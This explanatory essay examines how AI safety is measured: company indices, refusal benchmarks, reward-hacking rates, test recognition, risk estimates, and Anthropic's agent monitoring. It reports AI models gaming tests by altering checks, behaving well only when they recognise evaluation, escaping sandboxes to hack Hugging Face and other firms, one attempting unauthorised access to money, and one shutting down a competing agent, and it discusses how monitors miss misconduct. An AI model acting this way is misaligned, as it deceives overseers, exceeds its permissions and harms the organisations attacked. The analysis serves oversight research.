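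Even if the indicators, graders and companies had all stayed the same, risk could have changed without changing the score. The winter edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the summer edition up to 3 June 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Precautions that earned a C+ for a weaker model might deserve a lower grade for Mythos. The experts are supposed to apply absolute standards, but those standards concern a company's practices, which can become inadequate as models improve. On the institute's summer 2026 page, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies have backed away from promises to match their safety measures to their models' capabilities.

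### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which makes *open models* that anyone can download and modify, responded that the index doesn't suit the way it develops AI, according to an AFP story published by NDTV. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said he was very disappointed that a European company had come last. He also said Mistral had not replied to the survey despite many requests.

The objection has some merit. One indicator, for example, measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that keeps its models on its own computers can block such training, but Mistral can't control what people do with a copy they have downloaded, or monitor their machines for misuse.

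The indicator may still be fair. If open models are more dangerous because people can strip out their safeguards, an index of danger should give them lower scores. An index of how responsibly a company behaves, given its business model, might leave the indicator out. The institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, which fits the second purpose better, though the decision to release an open model is also part of a company's conduct.

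The objection can't explain most of Mistral's low score. Any company can publish a safety framework or a policy for protecting whistleblowers, and Mistral had published neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models, and both scored more than twice as high.

The institute's website lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This makes the index a target as well as a source of information. A company that publishes a whistleblower policy only to get a better grade has still done something useful. Signing a voluntary commitment takes less effort. The four companies without a safety framework got some credit for such signatures, which one expert dismissed as generic.

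### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

*Toward a safer future*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced an index of models instead of companies. The firm measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

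The index combines four public tests with the firm's own, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when users try common ways of getting around its refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political slant, where people disagree about the right answer, and privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context.

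This choice avoids many arguments about values, but at least one remains. Artificial Analysis combines the two rates into a mean that gives more weight to refusals:

$$S = w R + (1 - w) H$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, $H$ is the percentage of harmless requests it answers, and $w$ is above one half. The formula assumes an arithmetic mean. If $w$ is two-thirds, a useless model that refuses everything scores 67, which is higher than the 66 scored by a model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. With a larger $w$, the useless model would outrank even more useful models than this one. A geometric mean would give the useless model a score of zero.

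One of the four public tests, Scale AI's *Fortress*, reports the two rates separately instead of combining them. It contains more than 1,010 dangerous prompts written by experts, each with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and prints the rate of unnecessary refusals beside it. A hospital that needs frank answers about poisons and a school that would rather have too many refusals than too few can then choose different models from the same table. With a single score, both would have to accept someone else's balance between preventing harmful content and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

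The index also treats open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters that block dangerous requests. It runs open models on its own computers without such filters, because a determined criminal could do the same. This is a fair way to compare what criminals can get from each model, but it probably overstates the danger of an open model that a business runs behind its own filters.

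Artificial Analysis consulted Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 other organisations about which harms mattered most. Companies know what goes wrong in practice, but some also make AI models, and the choice of harms can affect how well those models score.

### Agents that cheat

A refusal test can't detect harm that nobody requested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, so there was no harmful request for them to refuse. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers how models behave when they act on their own.

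TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might instead alter the test of whether the program works. Gray Swan gives models 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by three other OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were next, both at 4.1%. Grok 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates of 10% or more. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences across the whole tracker, with open models doing worst.

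Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. With $n$ independent chances and a cheating rate of $p$, the probability that an agent cheats at least once is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an agent has 50 such chances a day, at a rate of 4.1% it cheats at least once on about 88% of days. At 0.8%, it still does so on about 33% of days. A business with 100 such agents would see cheating every day with either model, though far less with the second.

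One failure in 25 scenarios is 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly to get 0.8%. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but not how it would behave in others.

OpenAI leads this benchmark, while Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's index. Both results can be true, because a company can train a model that rarely cheats and still have weaker governance than its competitor. Averaging the two rankings would hide this difference and give a figure that is hard to use for any particular decision.

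| Score | What it rates | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's index | Companies' practices, plus some of their models' test results | Experts grade six domains, which have equal weights |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Models' answers to harmful and harmless requests | Weighted mean, with more weight on refusals |
| Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark | How often models cheat when working as agents | One rate for one hazard |

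### Whether safety scores measure capability

A safety score may rise simply because models have become more capable. To investigate this in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models, such as Llama 3, on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, as the capability score.

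The next step was to compare capability with the results of safety benchmarks. For this they used the *Spearman correlation*, which depends only on how the models rank. If no models tie, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank in capability and its rank in safety. Suppose five models rank in the same order on both, except that the second and third are swapped. Two of the differences are ±1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

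Two benchmarks that researchers used to measure *alignment*, or how well a model does what people want, correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which has 80 conversation questions that a language model grades, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both figures are close to the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68. Ren and colleagues regarded correlations below 0.4 as low.

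Safety scores also rose with training compute, with a correlation of 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. A company could probably have raised both scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when someone presents such a gain as progress in safety.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If stronger models give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, their users are safer. But criminals can also do more damage with stronger models, and a test of whether people like the answers measures only the benefit, not the added danger. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

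Later practice supports the criticism of Chatbot Arena, which researchers once used to measure alignment. For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute consulted rankings from the site, now called Arena, to decide which companies had the most capable models.

Ren and colleagues advised the makers of safety benchmarks to publish how strongly their scores correlate with capability. Artificial Analysis does something similar by charting its safety index against its measure of intelligence, so readers can see whether the safer models are simply the smarter ones. It charts the refusal rate separately. Most of Gray Swan's press coverage includes no such comparison. If the open models Gray Swan tested were less capable than the closed ones, capability may explain part of their poor results.

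Some safety tests have also become *saturated*, or too easy to separate the best models, as MMLU did. The institute's current-harms domain uses HELM Safety, a collection of tests from Stanford University. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists one of these tests, a set of 400 harmful requests, as saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* says the same of another, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. If every leading model scores 98% or 99% on a test, it has almost no effect on their ranking, whatever its weight in the index.

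HarmBench is saturated partly because Stanford's HELM Safety makes each request directly, whereas the original version disguised the requests with 16 methods of attack. A near-perfect score on the direct version shows that a model refuses direct requests but reveals little about how it responds to disguised ones. Scores from the two versions therefore can't form one time series.

Epoch AI joins old and new capability tests on a single scale, which works because a model that is good at one difficult benchmark tends to be good at others. A single scale suits safety less well, because a model that reliably refuses to help hackers may still flatter a depressed user or cheat on its work. One could still try to join safety tests this way, and the AIMS Lab already fits a simple form of item response theory to the answers on each test.

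One of the Future of Life Institute's experts argues that alignment may be working too well in cases of suicide and hacking, because the model agrees with a user in distress or obeys a criminal. A test that rewards models for pleasing users would miss both dangers. Refusal tests can detect when a model obeys a criminal, but a long conversation in which a chatbot gradually reinforces someone's despair may contain no request that it should have refused.

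### Larger models and lower misalignment scores

Anthropic's own tests show the same difficulty in 2026. The company runs automated tests that look for *misaligned* behaviour, such as deceiving users or pursuing goals that nobody gave the model, and a lower score means less of it. IT之家 lists the results that Kaplan cited, in order of the models' scale of pretraining:

| Model | Misalignment score |
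|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from the smallest model to the largest. In Ren and colleagues' terms, size and safety have a correlation of 1, but four models would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times. The models may also differ in how they were trained, so size may not be the cause.

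The trend has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may understand better what their developers want and do it. They may also be better at recognising tests, as Kaplan himself cautions, and behave well when they notice one.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then:

$$m = r\,(1 - q)$$

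Here $r$ is the rate when the model believes the situation is real, and $q$ is the share of tests it recognises. Larch, the invented assistant, fulfilled 6% of dangerous test requests in its first year and 2% in its second. It could have produced these results without any change in its behaviour towards real users, if it fulfilled 8% of the requests it believed were real in both years and recognised 25% of the tests in the first year and 75% in the second.

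A much smaller change in recognition could produce a trend like Anthropic's. If the same arithmetic applied to its scores, a rise in $q$ from 25% to 37% would lower them by 16%. Anthropic's larger models may still be better than its smaller ones, but interpreting the trend requires an estimate of $q$ for each model.

Testers can check what a model writes for signs that it recognised a test, and exclude the tests it recognised. This helps, but it introduces another bias. The tests that models recognise are probably the most artificial ones, which often contain the strongest temptations to misbehave. Excluding these leaves milder tests, so a model that recognises more tests will seem better behaved for that reason alone. Testers could reduce this bias by comparing models only on the tests that none of them recognised, though fewer tests would qualify with each new model. A model may also recognise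 a test without writing anything that reveals it.

The problem is likely to get worse. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated, and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. Bad results should remain more informative than good ones, because a model that recognises a test usually has more reason to behave well than badly. A rise in misalignment scores would therefore still be a warning worth acting on, but a fall would need supporting evidence from models' behaviour in ordinary use.

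## Tracking the risk of catastrophes that have not happened

Ordinary use quickly reveals common problems because millions of people run into them, but it reveals much less about disasters that might happen once in a century. AI had not caused such a disaster by December 2026, so the only data are from years without one.

### What an uneventful record can show

Suppose a disaster has the same chance $p$ of happening in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

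$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this result the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If each year is one trial, it takes about 300 years without a catastrophe to lower the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so widely used chatbots have existed for about four years. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 53% a year. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore strong evidence only against the view that one was more likely than not in each of those years, which hardly anyone holds.

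Even that bound assumes that the risk was the same every year, and AI changes too fast for that. Suppose the yearly risk was 0.1% in 2023 and has tripled every year since. The chance of having no catastrophe from 2023 through 2026 would be 96%, compared with 99.6% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't show whether the risk tripled each year or stayed constant, although the tripling risk would reach 8.1% in 2027.

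Counting uses instead of years gives many more trials. If an AI agent completes a million tasks without serious harm, the upper bound is three harmful tasks per million. At 100 million tasks a year, that bound still allows 300 harmful ones. METR (2026) relied partly on such evidence in March, citing weeks of deployment without major incidents when it assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't often commit obvious sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't do so in unusual circumstances, because a million ordinary tasks may not include any of those circumstances.

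### Asking experts

The simplest substitute for a record of past catastrophes is to ask people who know the subject for a probability. Some researchers survey hundreds or thousands of specialists, others run forecasting tournaments, and many public figures volunteer a number in interviews. The *AI Safety Clock*, a web page from the Swiss business school IMD, lists several public figures' estimates. Elon Musk puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20–30%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe to civilisation at 10–15%, and Yoshua Bengio puts it at 10%.

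Hinton's and Musk's figures are similar, but they can't be compared directly because Musk didn't give a period. Hinton's 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If Musk meant the next ten years, the middle of his range would be about 2.8% a year, eight times Hinton's rate.

In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the wording of questions affected answers about risk as well as dates. The median estimate was 5% when researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome, so the second scenario can't be more likely than the first.

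Experts also disagree widely, and a better questionnaire would not close the gap. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely brought the two groups closer. The specialists knew more about AI and the superforecasters had been right more often about other things, so each group had reason to trust its own estimate, and there are no past cases of human extinction to test either group against.

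As with the Future of Life Institute's grades, a panel's estimate can change when its membership changes. If five experts put the yearly risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, replacing the one who said 0.5% with a newcomer who says 5% raises the median from 2% to 5%. How the deadline is worded also matters. If nothing else changes, the chance of a catastrophe "by 2036" should fall a little with each uneventful year, while the chance "within ten years" should stay the same.

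In autumn 2026, people who were already worried became more worried, so the change can't have come from new members joining a panel. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people in the same circle still thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

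The change is weaker evidence than the number of alarmed people suggests. The group is small, and Mother Jones found that the most influential new evidence was one study, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important data. If ten experts raise their estimates after reading the same study, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study.

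### Clocks

IMD maintains a symbolic clock on which midnight marks the point when AI systems outside human control could do significant harm. The team follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a proprietary dashboard, and adds its own research and experts' opinions. It assesses AI's *sophistication* (how well it reasons), *autonomy* (how well it works without people) and *execution* (how much it can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). Regulation and companies' safety policies can move the clock back.

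| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances and regulators' difficulty in keeping pace |
| Early 2025 | 24 | Open-source AI, better agents, American deregulation and competition with China |
| 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, agents in ordinary businesses, robots and military use |

IMD presents the clock as more rigorous than individual experts' guesses, arguing that combining independent assessments by people with different expertise improves accuracy. Combining assessments does help when the assessors make different mistakes, but it helps less when they all read the same news.

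The bigger difficulty is that a minute doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk. The move from 29 to 18 minutes could mean that risk rose by a tenth or that it tripled. A single reading also hides changes that pull in opposite directions. In 2026 the European Union had begun to enforce its AI law, which should have moved the clock back, but readers see only the final 18 minutes. Outsiders can recalculate many composite indices with different weights, but they can't do this with the clock because its dashboard is proprietary.

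The model for such clocks is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. It began at seven minutes to midnight because the artist who designed the magazine's cover thought that looked good. Experts later took over setting the time. They moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, when the Cold War was ending, and forward to 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

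Critics point out that the Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. In 1963 it moved back to 12. The usual defence is that the crisis lasted only 13 days, while the clock tracks slower changes such as arms treaties. That is a fair description of what the clock measures, but it means the clock can fail to reflect a short crisis, even one this dangerous. The Bulletin has also widened the range of dangers it considers, adding climate change in 2007 and now including AI, so the 1962 and 2026 readings don't measure the same thing.

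Both clocks are better at getting public attention. A new setting makes news and comes with a written explanation that people can dispute. IMD says that its numbers are meant to highlight trends and start discussions, and that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI. A clock can succeed for that purpose without being accurate, but a government that wanted to trigger an emergency measure at ten minutes to midnight would need a much more reliable clock.

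### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Engineers who can't count disasters often break one down into steps and estimate each separately. Here is a simple model, with invented numbers, of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe in a given year:

1. A model makes a serious attempt to escape its developer's control: 10%.
2. Monitoring fails to stop the attempt in time: 20%.
3. The escaped model causes a catastrophe: 5%.

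$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

The yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. Unlike a single guess, an estimate made in steps lets people see where they disagree and sometimes measure a step. For example, a company could test its monitoring on staged escape attempts and replace the 20% with the result.

The answer is much less certain than any of its parts. Suppose each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the typical range is narrower:

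$$3^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.7$$

The risk would then probably lie between 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 150. But the errors in an AI risk model are often related. For instance, an AI system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can make both the first and second estimates too low.

The steps can also depend on one another. The second number has to be the chance that monitoring fails given that a model is seriously trying to escape. A monitor that misses 20% of ordinary misconduct might miss 80% of escape attempts by a model capable enough to plan one. That change alone would raise the risk to 1 in 250.

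A model of this kind also covers only the routes someone thought of. For example, a catastrophe could begin with a criminal stealing an AI system, but the three steps don't include theft. A full assessment adds up the risks from many routes and allows for the ones nobody has listed.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and it survived after they closed off the leak in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

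The Davis-Besse event was a precursor of the accident at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored precursors since 1979. Its analysts start with a model of the power station that lists the safety equipment and how often each part fails. They mark whatever failed in the actual event as failed and leave everything else at its normal failure rate. They then calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been severely damaged.

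For example, suppose a storm cuts a power station off from the electricity grid. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a 95% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. Both generators start and nothing happens, but the event still gets a score:

$$0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00002$$

That is 1 in 50,000. If one generator had been out for repair during the storm, the score would have been 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Real analyses also include shared causes of failure, such as contaminated fuel in both generators.

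The commission treats an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Analysts scored this at about 6 in 1,000.

Regulators can add up the scores to follow risk over time. A year with 50 events at 1 in 50,000 and one at 1 in 1,000 has a total of 0.002. Half of that comes from the single worst event, which a plain count of events would not show. Unlike a count of meltdowns, the total can also change from year to year without a disaster.

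### The escapes of July 2026

AI developers have now had precursor incidents too. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that the models had been free on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. They also broke into other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that was never meant for release, and OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.

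In response to the news, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing before release.

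Comparing the safety barriers in the two best-documented cases shows how much protection was left:

| Barrier | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | The models got around it | A configuration error had left them connected |
| Safeguards against hacking | Reduced for the tests | Absent during the tests |
| Prompt detection | Several days late | About seven months late for the earliest case |
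| Limits on what the models were trying to do | Mostly held, since they wanted answers to a test | Mostly held, though one model tried to access money without permission |

The damage was limited, but several barriers had failed at once. A nuclear analyst would ask how likely the remaining ones were to fail too. Suppose one analyst estimates a 1% chance that the escaped models would have pursued something much more harmful, a 10% chance that nobody would have stopped them in time, and a 1% chance that they could then have caused a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a score of 1 in 100,000. Another analyst estimates 10%, 50% and 10%, which gives 1 in 200. On the nuclear scale, the event would be a minor precursor by the first score and a significant one by the second.

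Nuclear analysts disagree less because they have decades of records on how often generators fail to start, while nobody has a comparable record of how often escaped models change their aims. A capable model may also look for a way around the equipment meant to stop an accident, which a generator doesn't do. This makes AI's barriers less independent, so multiplying their failure rates gives a less reliable estimate of the overall risk.

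The cause of an event also affects its score. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reprints a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter attributed the Claude incidents to the configuration error rather than to misaligned goals, and Anthropic later withdrew from that position. Fixing the configuration removes most of the danger if the error was the whole cause. But if the models would also have ignored signs that the systems were real, the same behaviour could recur wherever an agent has internet access.

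The number of precursors also depends heavily on who looks for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only because it was collecting transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

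Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in the wide search of 481 million is one in 120 million. The lower rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the wide search's transcripts. For a rate of escapes, the exposure should be the number of tests in which an escape was possible.

American nuclear operators must report specified kinds of events, so their event counts are fairly consistent over time. AI companies reported a cluster of escapes in the summer of 2026 partly because one victim had gone public and others then checked their records. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported a week after the announcement that AI executives had also pressed OpenAI for more detail. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, thinks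 it was lucky that anyone discovered the incident, and calls for mandatory logging of untested models and mandatory reports of incidents this large. Without such rules, a rise in reported precursors could mean only that companies had started looking for them.

A cruder score may be more reliable for now. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how deceptive the AI agent was and by how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. This requires no guesses about events that didn't happen, but it measures the agent's conduct rather than how close the incident came to disaster. An agent that lies about having proofread a report may rank high for deception even though it endangers nobody. Regulators could add the number of barriers that failed, the number that held, and the time until someone noticed. Analysts could agree on most of these figures, and a worsening trend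 would be a warning even without an estimated probability of catastrophe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk rating

Companies have begun to publish overall judgements of catastrophic risk, which come closest to the indicator the public would like to have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation posted on LessWrong, notes that the 186-page report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the argument about misalignment has a formal structure.

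That argument resembles the three-step model, but uses words instead of numbers. Two of its eight claims are that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if such a misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 25% chance that mitigation fails would put the risk at 0.25%. Another who takes them to mean 10% and 50% would put it at 5%, although both accept the same claims.

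Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, links the change to behaviour in controlled tests, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. But Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change may reflect greater caution as well as greater danger. The company had also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the February report, so those parts of the two reports are harder to compare.

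METR examined the misalignment rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

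Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. A low rating based on limited capabilities no longer holds once a stronger model arrives, though good safeguards might protect against that model too.

Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

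Readers of a risk report need to know how often the company's method misses a high risk before they can tell how much a "low" rating should reassure them. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the method would produce a "low" rating in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 70% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating would then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the method produced a "low" rating in just 10% of high-risk cases, the same result would reduce the estimate to about 3%.

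In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold is of limited use if people still can't tell, months later, whether a model has crossed it.

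Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. No settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to pass them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that outsiders can judge it and develop better standards.

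Researchers can at least measure how often a method misses a known problem. They can train some models to misbehave in secret, mix them with ordinary ones, and see how many the company's assessors identify. The rule of three is useful here because these trials don't take a year each. If the assessors catch all of 10 planted models, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, but if they catch all of 60, the upper bound falls to about 5%. These bounds apply only to misalignment that resembles the planted kind, and a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch than one researchers designed.

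## What AI companies measure about themselves and who checks it

Testing a company's assessors with planted models requires the company's cooperation. So does finding out how much of its research is done by AI, how its AI agents behave inside the company, or where its computing power goes. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

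Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports three figures: how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to update the figures regularly and would like its competitors to publish similar ones.

### How much of the research Claude leads

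Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task alone. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

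A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

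If the index rises, people are doing less of the work of building the next model. Anthropic thinks this could speed up progress and make AI systems harder to understand and control. But the index can jump after a small improvement, because it counts only tasks that reach AL4. If 25 of every 100 tasks in February were just short of AL4, a slightly better model could bring them all to that level and raise the index by 25 points.

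The result also depends on how Anthropic divides up the work. If it lists data cleaning as five tasks and the choice of what to train next as one, the index gives data cleaning more weight. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A new version of the Claude judge might grade more generously than the old one. The company could check this by having both versions and some people grade the same sample of tasks.

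The index doesn't measure speed either. If AI does a share $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

$$\frac{1}{(1 - a) + a/k}$$

Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time. Even if Claude finished them instantly, the whole process would be only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks that Claude and people work on together.

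### How closely Anthropic watches its agents

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company measures its oversight of them by *coverage* (the share of actions that a monitor examines), *latency* (how long the monitor takes) and *escalation rate* (how often it passes something on for further review). An online monitor examined every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that month.

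Another system reads transcripts of finished work. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in 2,000.

Higher coverage and lower latency are improvements if the monitor stays equally good. The block rate is harder to interpret, because it combines the agents' behaviour with the monitor's accuracy:

$$\text{block rate} = b\,d + (1 - b)\,f$$

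Here $b$ is the share of attempted actions that are harmful, $d$ is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks, and $f$ is the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. One block in 47,000 actions is about 21,000 blocks per billion. If the monitor blocked nothing by mistake, then about 2,400 harmful actions per billion got through if it caught 90% of them, and about 190,000 if it caught 10%. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in 50,000, nearly all the blocks were false alarms.

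A rise in the rate could mean that the agents are behaving worse, that the monitor has improved, or that Anthropic has tightened its rules. Readers could tell these apart only if the company published how many staged harmful actions the monitor catches and its false alarm rate.

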